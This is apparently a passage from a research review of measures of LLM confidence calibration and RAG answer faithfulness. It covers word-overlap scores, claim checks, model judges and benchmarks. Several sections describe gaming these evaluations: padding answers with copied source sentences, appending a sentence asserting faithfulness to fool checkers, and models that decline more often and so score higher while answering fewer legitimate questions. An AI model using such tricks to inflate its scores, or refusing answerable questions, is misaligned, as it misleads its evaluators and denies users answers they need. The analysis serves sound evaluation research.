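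In a second run, on maths problems, the Brier reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate classifier did equally well on ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). Damani and colleagues also report that the trained model sometimes still gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

The derivation shows which stated confidence would maximize the reward, but it doesn't show that training will find it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training learns only from confidence values that the model already produces. If every sampled response states 95%, training has no response with a better number to reinforce. The models whose confidence varies least may therefore be the hardest to improve this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) derives the same optimum for a weighted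 version of the reward and adds that developers still have to check calibration on new data. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier reward and also uses the confidence that a model states while still reasoning.

### Teaching a small model from its own samples

Fine-tuning on written examples avoids this problem, because the examples can contain confidence values the model would never have produced. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried this on Gemma 3 4B, which had stated a confidence near 100% for 97.7% of its trivia answers. He had the model answer each of 2,000 training questions ten times, then set a target confidence for each question based on the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model to write its most common answer followed by that target.

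The preregistered version failed. AUROC on 1,000 new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the model stated a confidence near 100% even more often. Cacioli had kept only the training questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it falsehoods. That removed 893 questions, most of which had a target confidence of 5%. Nearly all the remaining examples had a target of 95%, so the model learned to write 95%.

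Cacioli then put the removed questions back, a change he had not preregistered. AUROC rose to 0.774. Training on the same targets in random order gave 0.501, so the gain did not come from practising the format. But the new model used almost only two values:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |

These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18. Recalibration could map stated confidence of 95% to 77% and 5% to 22%, which would fix the scale and keep the ranking. It would not recover the accuracy, which fell to 49.7%. Part of the improvement in AUROC may come from the change in the model's answers, if the new ones are easier to sort into right and wrong.

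The training questions were all trivia. On MMLU, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the model had also started formatting its answers differently, so the gain is hard to interpret. The experiment used one model and one training run.

The term "self-consistency" in the title of Cacioli's paper is misleading. It normally means agreement among samples, which anyone can compute without knowing the right answer. Cacioli's targets count correct samples, so they require an answer key. The ten-sample signal requires one too, and its reported AUROC of 0.999 amounts to predicting whether the model is right from how often it is right. A probe of the original model's activations, which reached 0.837, is a fairer comparison. Even after training, the model's written confidence predicted correctness less well than that probe.

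### Fine-tuning for other purposes

Most companies fine-tune a model to do a task better, but this can also change its confidence scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 scores before and after fine-tuning six models on translation, reading questions or maths. The scores came from token probabilities or agreement among samples, not from stated confidence. After fine-tuning, the scores were worse at ranking answers by quality in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, and better in 104. The paper calls this ranking ability calibration, but it is closer to discrimination.

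The near-even split may be partly an artefact. Average token probability measures confidence and average token entropy measures uncertainty, so the two should give similar results once the sign of one is reversed. But in all 18 combinations of model and task, the reported changes are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. For one model on translation, they are +0.209 and −0.208. This would happen if the calculation had treated high entropy as high confidence.

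Average token probability doesn't have this problem. After fine-tuning, it ordered answers better in 13 of the 18 combinations and worse in five, four of which were on maths. For Llama 3.1 8B on maths, the ordering score fell by 0.257 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 a random one. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't generally ruin confidence scores, but the changes are large enough that a test from before fine-tuning is a poor guide to the model afterwards. Any cutoff or recalibration map that a developer fitted to the old model may no longer suit it either.

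## What does word overlap measure when it is reported as faithfulness?

A program that counts shared words produced the faithfulness score in the boiler record, so a model that stated its confidence better would get the same score. Developers have good reasons to use such counts: they take little compute, are repeatable, need no reference answer or second model, and show exactly which words failed to match.

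Word overlap has some connection with whether a source supports a statement, because an invented name or number usually adds a word that the source lacks. But support depends on how the words combine, which a simple count of shared words doesn't measure.

### The formulas

Relari's documentation for its testing package continuous-eval lists three word-matching measures under the name "faithfulness". The simplest is token overlap precision. For an answer with *c* tokens $a_1, \dots, a_c$ and a source *S*,

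$$P = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in S]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, call the same share "coverage" and treat it as a measure of copying.

ROUGE-L precision takes word order into account. It divides the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest run of tokens that both texts contain in the same order with gaps allowed, by the length of the answer:

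$$P_L = \frac{\text{LCS}(A, S)}{c}$$

BLEU counts matching sequences of one to four tokens:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\bigl(1, e^{1 - r/c}\bigr)\cdot \exp\Bigl(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Bigr)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the answer's *n*-token sequences that also occur in the source, $w_n$ is a weight, usually ¼, and *r* is the length of the source. The first factor penalizes short texts. This makes sense in translation, BLEU's original use, because a translation much shorter than its reference has probably left something out. But an answer should usually be shorter than its source. For a 10-token answer and a 100-token passage, the penalty multiplies the score by about 0.0001.

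Relari then turns sentence scores into one score for the answer. It defines faithfulness as the share of the answer's *m* sentences whose score $s_j$ reaches a threshold, set at 0.5:

$$F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[s_j \ge 0.5]$$

In the package's example, the source names William Shakespeare as the author of *Romeo and Juliet*. The answer says that he wrote the play and was born in Ireland. Token overlap precision is 0.8 for the sentence about the play and 0 for the one about Ireland, so *F* is 0.5. The BLEU scores for the same sentences are 0.69 and 0.05, which should also give 0.5, but the page shows their average, 0.37. The package therefore seems to use "faithfulness" for two different calculations.

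### The refund example

Suppose the source reads, "The refund takes five business days and does not cover shipping." The table shows the scores for three possible answers under the standard formulas, with every word counted as a token.

| Answer | Does the source support it? | Token overlap precision | ROUGE-L precision | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund takes five business days and does cover shipping. | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
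| The refund does not cover shipping. | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Postage is excluded. | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false answer gets a perfect precision score because all ten of its words occur in the source. Its only error is a missing "not", which doesn't lower the score because precision counts only the words an answer contains. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so the omission doesn't break the match there either. BLEU gives the false answer a lower score because "does cover" never occurs in the source, but that score is still far above the one for the short true answer, "Postage is excluded", which has no words in common with the source.

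Developers often adjust these counts, for example by removing common words, but that doesn't help here. Lists of common words often include "not", and the false answer still matches completely once they are removed. Stemming, which reduces words to a common root, would match "boiler" with "boilers" and raise the boiler answer from 0.88 to 1.0, but it can't connect "postage" with "shipping".

Another adjustment gives rare words a higher weight *w*:

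$$P_w = \frac{\sum_i w(a_i)\,\mathbf{1}[a_i \in S]}{\sum_i w(a_i)}$$

Whatever the weights, the score is 1 if every token matches, because the two sums are then equal, and 0 if none matches. Changing the weights therefore cannot correct the refund scores.

Weights do help with invented details. In the answer "The refund takes nine business days and does not cover shipping," every word except "nine" matches, so the score is 10 out of 11, or 0.91. If "nine" has a weight of five and every other word a weight of one, the score drops to 0.67.

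### Agreement with human judgements

*FEQA* (2020) calls the word overlap between a summary sentence and its document "a straightforward metric for faithfulness" and tests it against human scores.

Word overlap would tend to miss a kind of error that Maynez and colleagues call an intrinsic hallucination, in which a summary combines material from the source into a claim the source doesn't make. One article in their study is about Zac Goldsmith's campaign to become mayor of London and mentions his rival Sadiq Khan. A summary of it begins "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", although the article never says that Khan had been mayor. Three annotators checked each of 2,500 summaries, and more than 70% of the summaries contained unsupported material. Most of that material came from outside the article, and word overlap is more likely to detect errors of that kind.

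The same study found that ROUGE agreed with human judgements of faithfulness less well than entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another. However, the study computed ROUGE against a journalist's summary, not against the article, so this result is weak evidence about overlap with the source. *FFCI* (2020) tried both comparisons on the same kind of summary and found that ROUGE, computed in the usual way, correlated only weakly with human judgements. When *FFCI* used its own method of matching a summary to the source, ROUGE did better than QAGS, a question-answering metric that needs much more computation.

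The strongest support for token overlap precision in question answering comes from Adlakha and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*. They call it K-Precision (K for knowledge). They gave four models questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and had people judge whether the passage supported the response fully, partially or not at all. Of the 544 responses they kept, 85.3% were fully supported. They compared automatic scores with these judgements.

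| Score | Rank correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.55 |
| K-Precision | 0.50 |
| K-Precision, ignoring words from the question | 0.44 |
| Q², a check based on generated questions and entailment | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.24 |
| BERTScore precision, which compares word meanings | 0.23 |
| K-F1 | −0.10 |

K-Precision did almost as well as the best model judge of 2023 and better than several more complicated methods. K-F1 failed because it also lowers the score when the answer leaves out parts of the passage, which nearly every good answer does.

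Still, 0.50 is only a moderate correlation, and it rests on about 80 responses that lacked full support. The partially supported ones tended to follow the passage's wording with small changes, which are hard to detect by counting shared words. In one case the passage gave a dragonfly's cruising speed as about 9.9 mph and GPT-3.5 wrote 10–15 mph, but most of the surrounding words would still match.

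Copying whole sentences doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) studies unfaithful summaries made of text copied from the source. Suppose a policy reads: "Store credit has no fees. The refund takes five days. It does not cover shipping." A summary that keeps only the first and last sentences has a token overlap precision of 1.0, but "it" now refers to store credit instead of the refund.

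A company that replaces its word-overlap score with a trained metric may still, without knowing it, be measuring mostly how much the system copies. Durmus and colleagues compared two metrics based on entailment models, FactCC and DAE, with human ratings of summaries from 16 systems. They also compared the metrics with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density, while DAE had correlations of 0.38 and 0.76. Density itself agreed with the human ratings about as well as DAE did.

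### Overlap with a reference answer

Researchers also use word overlap to decide which answers count as correct. They compare each answer with a reference answer instead of the source, so the score is a proxy for correctness, not faithfulness. Marking errors from this method can distort the evidence on confidence, just as the wrong labels on HLE and TriviaQA can.

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, studied a common rule that labels an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 score against the reference is below 0.3. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the reference that the answer contains. Suppose the reference has two words and a correct answer of *c* words contains both in order. Precision is then 2/*c* and recall is 1, so

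$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{2}{c} \cdot 1}{\frac{2}{c} + 1} = \frac{4}{c+2}$$

This is below 0.3 whenever *c* is 12 or more. Reference answers in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, average about two words, so the rule will often label a correct answer as a hallucination just because the model wrote a full sentence.

Janiak and colleagues had three people judge 200 answers by Mistral 7B to such questions. Only 40% of the answers that the ROUGE rule labelled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o mini labelled as hallucinations when used as a judge. The sample overstates how often the rule fails, because the team deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Across three full question sets, ROUGE agreed with the judge's labels better than BERTScore, BLEU and two other metrics did.

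The team then tested several methods of detecting hallucinations against both sets of labels. These included perplexity, which is a form of token confidence, and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. They also included Eigenscore, which measures how consistent the model's internal activations are across sampled answers.

| Method (Mistral 7B, Natural Questions) | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
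|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Perplexity goes from very good to slightly better than chance. That is a drop of 31% from the higher figure. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower one. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity and semantic entropy did about as well on average with one set of labels as with the other, so the size of the distortion depends on the model.

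Answer length explains at least part of it. The ROUGE rule labels long answers as hallucinations, and some detection methods also respond to length. In Mistral's answers, Eigenscore had a correlation of 0.89 with length. Such a method can appear to detect errors when it mainly detects long answers. Repeating the content of Mistral's answers several times, without adding any information, raised the measured AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.852 to 0.964. Answers that the judge labeled wrong also tended to be longer, though, so length does carry some information about errors.

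Clinical results show that scoring by word overlap can change which system looks best. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) compared ways of selecting sentences from patient records before Qwen2.5 7B answered a question about the patient. The main measure was the verdict of a model judge, Claude Haiku. Another measure counted an answer as correct if it contained at least half of the expected answer's tokens.

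| Selection method | Questions | Correct by overlap | Correct by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking, answer 30–50% of the way through the record | 9 | 44.4% | 0% |
| Reranking, all questions | 83 | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| Basu's own method, all questions | 83 | 8.4% | 25.3% |

The contrast between 44.4% and 0% comes from only four answers out of nine, so the overall figures are better evidence. Reranking, which uses a second model to reorder the search results, scores slightly higher than Basu's method on overlap but far lower according to the judge. Overlap scored one system too high and the other too low, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct the error.

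In one example, the question was whether a patient took lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and the model's reply was that the drug was mentioned in the medication assessment section. That reply gets full marks for overlap because it contains the expected word, but it doesn't answer the question. No clinician checked the results, so the judge's figures are estimates. Basu's method scored even higher, at 32.5%, with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

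Some measures of overlap with references are still useful. Adlakha and colleagues found that, on 1,200 answers, recall had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human judgements of correctness, compared with 0.47 for F1 and 0.67 for GPT-4. Recall does better than F1 because extra words don't lower it. However, they warn that recall may give a statement and its negation the same score.

### Rare names in search results

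The best case for overlap comes from search agents, models that run several searches and read pages before they answer. Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence: Test-Time Scaling for Multi-Turn Search Agents via Retrieval Grounding*, had agents attempt each question eight times and combined the eight answers in a weighted vote. The weight of each run was its token overlap precision against the best-matching document *d* among the documents *D* that it had retrieved:

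$$w = \max_{d \in D}\frac{|T(\text{answer}) \cap T(d)|}{|T(\text{answer})|}$$

*T* is the set of distinct words left in a text after removing about 130 common ones. The answer here includes the explanation the agent writes with it. The calculation took about 0.3 milliseconds per run.

The team compared this vote with a simple majority and with DeepConf, which weights runs by token confidence. Overlap was best or tied for best in all 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. In their most detailed test, which used 830 questions and the model Tongyi-DeepResearch, the majority vote got 62.0% right, DeepConf 65.7% and overlap 71.1%. Most of the gain over DeepConf came from 122 questions on which only one or two of the eight runs were right. On those questions, overlap chose the right answer 84% of the time and DeepConf 49%.

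Token confidence does badly in this setting because the model copies from the document in its input. The model gives copied words a high probability whether or not they answer the question. The median run copied 93% of its content words, so right and wrong runs ended up with similar confidence.

Word overlap differed between correct and incorrect runs mainly for names and numbers. The gap in average overlap was 0.145 for numbers, 0.092 for capitalized names and only 0.010 for common words. The team then replaced the documents or the words to see how much of the overall gap would remain.

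| Comparison | Gap between correct and incorrect runs |
|---|---|
| Answer with its own documents | 0.080 |
| Answer with documents from another run on the same question | 0.080 |
| Answer with documents from a different question | 0.025 |
| Random words of the same length | 0.002 |

The drop to 0.025 shows that the score depends on how well the answer matches documents specific to the question, and the drop to 0.002 rules out length as the explanation. In the second row, the gap was just as large with documents that a different run had retrieved, which makes it hard to call the score faithfulness. The score seems to reflect whether the answer's names and numbers appear in pages about the question.

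Kook and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of successful retrieval, which fits their data better. Correct runs found 94% of the documents known to contain the evidence, while incorrect runs found 31%. This comparison and the gap combine easy and hard questions, so they may partly reflect questions on which every run searched badly. The vote is stronger evidence because it compares runs on the same question.

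Overlap still failed in the way one would expect from the refund example. At least one run was right on 616 questions, but the vote chose a wrong answer on 26 of them. In 24 of those cases, a wrong run had found documents on the right topic and matched their wording more closely than a correct run did, but had drawn the wrong conclusion. The method also lost its advantage over DeepConf when agents had to answer with only a name, because there was too little text to compare. Planted false documents would raise the score of any run that copied from them.

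### Choosing systems by their overlap

Durmus and colleagues also tested how well different metrics work for choosing between systems, which is how AutoRAG's leaderboard uses them. For each pair of summarization systems, they checked whether a metric gave the better score to the one that people had rated as more faithful. They then repeated the test with only the systems that people had rated above 4.5 out of 5 and that copied relatively little.

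| Metric | All pairs ranked correctly | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (token overlap precision) | 57% | 27% |
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Guessing would get about 50%. Density worked well across all the systems because those that copied more also tended to be more faithful. Among good systems with similar amounts of copying, the first four metrics ranked the worse system higher more often than the better one. Only the last metric, which Durmus and colleagues trained so that its internal representation would not reveal density, stayed above chance. A developer who has already removed the obviously bad versions is likely to be comparing systems like these.

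Overlap scores can also improve while a system becomes less useful. Adlakha and colleagues told models to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer, and counted that phrase as if it were part of the source. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5's K-Precision rose from 81.5% to 96.3%. But when the passages included the right one, it refused to answer 39% of the time, up from 2%. Llama 2 also refused more often, yet its K-Precision fell from 83.3% to 76.5%, because it tended to explain its refusals in words that the passages didn't contain.

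Differences in which questions count can mislead as well. Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026), in *OrbitAI*, evaluated a workplace assistant with a rule-based check that they call faithfulness. It looks for expected facts in the evidence and for forbidden values in the answer, so it doesn't test every claim. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the results were:

| Configuration | Faithfulness | Questions included |
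|---|---|---|
| Model without documents | 1.000 | 20 unanswerable ones |
| Model with document search | 0.835 | All 100 |
| Agent with documents, tasks and chat | 0.900 | All 100 |

The model without documents got a perfect faithfulness score by declining to answer 20 questions that had no answer in the workspace, so a leaderboard of average faithfulness scores would rank it first. Its correctness over all 100 questions was 22.5%, against 74.5% for the agent. Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing its faithfulness score with the other two.

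Training models to maximize overlap would probably make these problems worse, although none of these studies tried it. A model could earn the full reward by copying an irrelevant sentence from the source. Adlakha and colleagues acknowledge that copying the whole passage would defeat K-Precision. They suggest also giving the model irrelevant passages and checking that it declines to answer. This would catch a model that always copies, but not one that answers relevant questions in the source's own words and leaves out a "not".

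Word overlap is most informative when the likely errors are invented names and numbers, the answers are several sentences long, and the scores compare answers to the same question from a system that nobody has tuned to raise them. Even then, low scores are more useful than high ones. A number that appears in the answer but not in the source is a good reason to check the answer, though it may be a correct sum or conversion. An answer can score 1.0 and still reverse the source's meaning, and finding that error takes a reader or a claim check.

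## Do claim checks and model judges measure faithfulness better?

A claim check splits an answer into single claims and tests each one against the source, so it can catch the missing "not" that word overlap didn't. The false refund answer contains two claims, that the refund takes five business days and that it covers shipping. The source supports the first and contradicts the second, so the answer scores 0.5, compared with 1.0 on token overlap precision. "Postage is excluded" scored 0 on overlap but scores 1.0 here, because the source supports its only claim.

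### How the check works

Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a documentation page for an open-source package that tests RAG systems, describes three steps. A language model lists the claims in the answer. A model then decides for each claim whether it follows from the retrieved passages, and a program computes

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the passages support}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

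In an example from Ragas, an answer gives Albert Einstein's country and date of birth. The context supports Germany but not 20 March 1879, so the score is 0.5.

Developers use two kinds of model for the second step. An entailment model is a classifier trained on pairs of texts to predict whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. It is usually much smaller than a chat model. It returns probabilities, so the tester has to choose a cutoff. A model judge is a general language model that receives the source, the claim and an instruction, and replies with a verdict.

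The cutoff affects the score a lot. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) used an entailment model to check the citations in research briefs written by a small model. One set of briefs scored 0.67 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 0.49 with a cutoff of 0.7.

Documentation describes the faithfulness score inconsistently. Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations*, a page for a monitoring product, defines it as the number of contradicting statements divided by the total, which would give a perfect answer 0. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the usual formula, but says that faithfulness measures whether explanations reflect the true factors behind a model's output, which a comparison of answer and source can't measure.

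### Where errors enter

Suppose the boiler tool answers, "Test the Model K relief valve every 12 months and have a certified engineer record the result." The passage says to test the valve every 12 months and record the result, but doesn't mention an engineer. The answer could get any of four scores, depending on how the check handles these two claims.

| What the check does | Claims accepted | Score |
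|---|---|---|
| Accepts the interval and rejects the engineer | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Splits the second claim into "record the result" and "a certified engineer must do it" | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Accepts the second claim because the passage supports part of it | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Accepts the second claim because the judge has learned that such work often requires an engineer | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Receives the passage without the words "Model K boilers" and can't tell which boiler it covers | 0 of 2 | 0 |

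The score of 0.67 isn't clearly wrong, because no rule sets how large a claim should be. But accepting the whole second claim is a mistake under the test from Rashkin and colleagues, because a careful reader wouldn't affirm that, according to the passage, a certified engineer must record the result.

In *GroUSE*, Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024) looked for such errors using 144 small test cases, each with a question, sources and an answer whose faults, if any, they already knew. Three people estimated the share of faithful facts in each answer, and a tool passed if its score was within 0.2 of their average. Ragas and a similar package, DeepEval, failed many cases even with GPT-4 as the judge. The two packages define faithfulness in much the same way, but their results differed considerably. Ragas gave 0.75 to an answer about Pluto and Neptune that the sources fully supported, the score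 it would give if it misjudged one claim in four.

A model judge's outside knowledge can make its scores wrong when the source contradicts what it learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, had GPT-4o mini score summaries against Wikipedia-based texts that other researchers had altered to state something false. In 3.1% of cases, it scored a true but unsupported summary higher than a false one that the altered text supported. With unaltered texts, it scored the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases. The error is rare, but it affects the documents a company most needs checked, such as a policy that changed after the judge's training.

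The splitting step can also miss a claim, which then can't lower the score. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) describes a model's Formula 1 race report that named Verstappen, a driver who wasn't in the data the model had received. The check looked only for certain types of fact, such as pit stops and finishing positions, so the report got a perfect score.

### Agreement with people

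Two studies from 2026 found very different levels of agreement between these checks and human judgement. In the first, *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three large models summarize clinical trials for doctors, patients and the organizations that pay for care. One annotator graded 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six qualities, and a small entailment model scored each sentence against the trial record. Williams combined the sentence scores in three ways. The best, average entailment probability, had a rank correlation of only 0.304 with the overall human grade (95% interval 0.03 to 0.53). Its correlation with the grade for unsupported claims, the quality a claim check should measure, was −0.058.

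In the second, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*) had two experts score the faithfulness of 50 answers from 0 to 1. The experts saw each answer with its question and context, but not each other's scores or those from Ragas, which used GPT-5.1 as its judge.

| Measure of agreement | The two experts | Ragas and expert 1 | Ragas and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
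| Pearson correlation | 0.956 | 0.830 | 0.771 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.674 | 0.464 | 0.400 |
| Scores within 0.1 of each other | 80% | 54% | – |

The judge's scores agreed well with the experts', but the experts agreed with each other more closely on every measure. Kendall correlation is much lower than Pearson correlation on the same data. Pearson measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, so a few very bad answers that everyone marks down can raise it a lot. Kendall compares the order of every pair of answers, including pairs with nearly equal scores.

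Small samples can't explain the whole difference between the studies. With 50 answers, the usual approximation puts the confidence interval for the 0.771 at about 0.63 to 0.86, well above Williams's. The two teams also asked people to judge different things. Levy and colleagues gave their experts the rule that Ragas follows, while Williams's overall grade covered missing outcomes and one-sided reporting, which a check of stated claims can't detect.

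A weak checker seems a more likely cause of the result for unsupported claims than the one Williams suggests, which is that an invented but plausible claim gets a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. A good entailment model should class such a claim as "neither" and give it a low score. This checker gave the three models' summaries average entailment probabilities of only 0.16 to 0.25, although the annotator's average grade for factual accuracy was 2.29 out of 3, so it probably missed support that a reader would have found.

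Correlations also shrink when nearly all the answers are good. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators rated the faithfulness of 100 answers from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.78. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this to the lack of variation in the ratings, not to real disagreement. The annotators' average ratings still had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the ratings from a model judge, Qwen3-32B.

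Raw agreement has the opposite weakness: it looks high when most verdicts are the same. *ragR* (2026), a version of the Ragas method for the programming language R, matched two annotators on 90% to 93% of faithfulness verdicts. But if the source supports 90% of the claims in a sample, a program that accepts every claim also gets 90%. *ragR* therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and was between 0.885 and 0.926.

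Some of the variation comes from the annotators. *MEMERAG* (2025) found that they agreed much more when given a flow chart and a separate label for hard cases, which raised AC1, a measure of agreement, to 0.81. Agreement can also be high because the task is easy. In *Ragas* (2023), the original paper on the package, annotators compared an answer written with the source to one written without it, and agreed about 95% of the time.

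### Agreement between judges

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often test one judge against another. But two judges can agree because they share a flaw, as two word-counting metrics can. For example, both may rely on memory to accept a true claim that the source doesn't support.

Two judges can also accept nearly the same share of claims while disagreeing about individual ones. Chaganti checked 9,226 claims with an entailment model and with HHEM, a classifier the company Vectara built for this purpose. The first accepted 51% of the claims and the second 52%, but they gave the same verdict on only 74.9%. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.50. Nobody labelled the claims by hand, so the comparison can't show which checker was right more often.

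Levy and colleagues found that even a judge that agrees well with people may agree poorly with another judge. On 220 examples, GPT-5.1's judgments had a correlation of only 0.44 with Claude Opus 4.7's. They also had two model annotators compare pairs of answers from 12 versions of a RAG system. The annotators agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.79), but their ranking of the versions had a correlation of −0.36 with the Ragas ranking. They had chosen pairs with similar Ragas scores, and 79% of the verdicts were ties, so this mainly shows that small differences in Ragas scores are a poor basis for choosing a version.

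Agreement with a strong judge can be equally misleading. Muller and colleagues compared Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained to grade text, with a Llama 3 8B model they had trained on GPT-4's evaluations. The two models agreed with GPT-4's faithfulness verdicts about equally well, scoring 0.55 and 0.57 out of 1. But Prometheus passed only 38% of the faithfulness test cases with known answers, and the Llama model passed 53%. GPT-4 passed 92%, and people passed 95%.

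### Omissions and padding

The formula counts only the claims in the answer, so a model can raise its score by making fewer claims. An answer with a single claim that the source supports scores 1.0, while an answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.9, even though the second may be far more useful.

A model can also raise its score by padding an answer with sentences copied from the source. If the source supports *s* of the answer's *n* claims, adding *m* copied sentences changes the score from *s*/*n* to (*s* + *m*)/(*n* + *m*). An answer consisting of one false claim scores 0, but adding nine copied sentences raises the score to 0.9.

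Measuring omissions requires a list of the facts an answer should contain. Santillana chose Formula 1 because a program can derive such a list from race data. He had six leading models explain tyre and pit-stop decisions, then measured their precision (the share of their claims that were supported), coverage (the share of listed facts they stated correctly) and F1 score, which combines the two.

In Portuguese, the most precise model came last on F1 and the least precise came first.

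| Model, reports in Portuguese | Precision | Coverage | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

Grok's coverage of 0.46 was only for Portuguese. In English, its coverage was 0.84 and it had the best F1 score of the six models. But the precision and F1 rankings differed from each other in all three languages tested, and in a second test on weather forecasts. In the English forecasts, Grok was the most precise model and covered 51% of the facts, while DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least precise and covered 85%.

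When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact that the data supported, their average coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. A scoring error may explain part of a drop as large as Grok's. He reports that failed requests to the claim extractor once counted as zeros, which reversed a ranking until he rescored the reports.

The same trade-off affects systems that use a claim check to revise their answers. When Chaganti added a step that dropped unsupported claims from research briefs, faithfulness rose from 0.44 to 0.69, but the share of relevant papers that the briefs cited fell from 0.39 to 0.27.

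An answer can leave out facts and still be complete. The boiler question asks only for a test interval, so one claim is enough to answer it. Most company documents don't come with a list of relevant facts, but someone can write down the two or three that each test question requires and check answers for those separately.

### Shallow cues

A checker might also base its verdicts on surface features instead of meaning. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human verdicts from features such as word overlap. All six checkers they tested did worse on examples where the classifier was confidently wrong than on those where it was confidently right. The drop was sharp for older checkers that use entailment or generated questions.

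Part of that drop comes from how the hard examples are chosen. By definition, they are the ones where surface cues mislead, so a checker that uses those cues even slightly will do worse on them. Examples with wrong human labels will also tend to end up in this group. The test therefore shows some reliance on surface cues, but it can't measure how much.

Their attempt to game the checkers is more convincing, because it didn't change any facts. They added text to the end of summaries, either the meaningless fragment "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary was faithful. Scores from the entailment model and three specialized checkers rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as when people corrected real errors. In an example chosen because the effect was large, the fragment raised one checker's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" from 0.005 to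 0.49. Scores from GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, barely changed.

### Current benchmark scores

The main public test of these checkers is LLM-AggreFact. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes it as 11 datasets of documents and claims, with a label for whether the document supports each claim. Checkers are scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so a checker that accepts every claim scores 50%.

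In October 2025, *HalluGuard* (2025) listed scores of 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, 77.4% for the specialized checker MiniCheck-7B and 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 15 November 2026, the best system on the leaderboard had 79.45%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51% for a system they sell, which puts questions about each claim to up to three models and combines the answers. Its lead of 0.06 points is far smaller than the margin of error of about one point. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the difference between the system and one of its three models used alone was also within the margin of error.

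Two points in a year is slow progress, and wrong labels may be part of the reason. *FaithLens* (2025) reports that an earlier review of two benchmarks, one of them LLM-AggreFact, found 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabeled. Scores also vary widely by dataset. GauntletScore got 91% on checks of reasoning steps but 60% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions. The other leading systems also scored about 60% on ExpertQA.

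Agents may be even harder to check. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested 14 models as hallucination detectors. On English records of agents at work, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 were each about 72% accurate.

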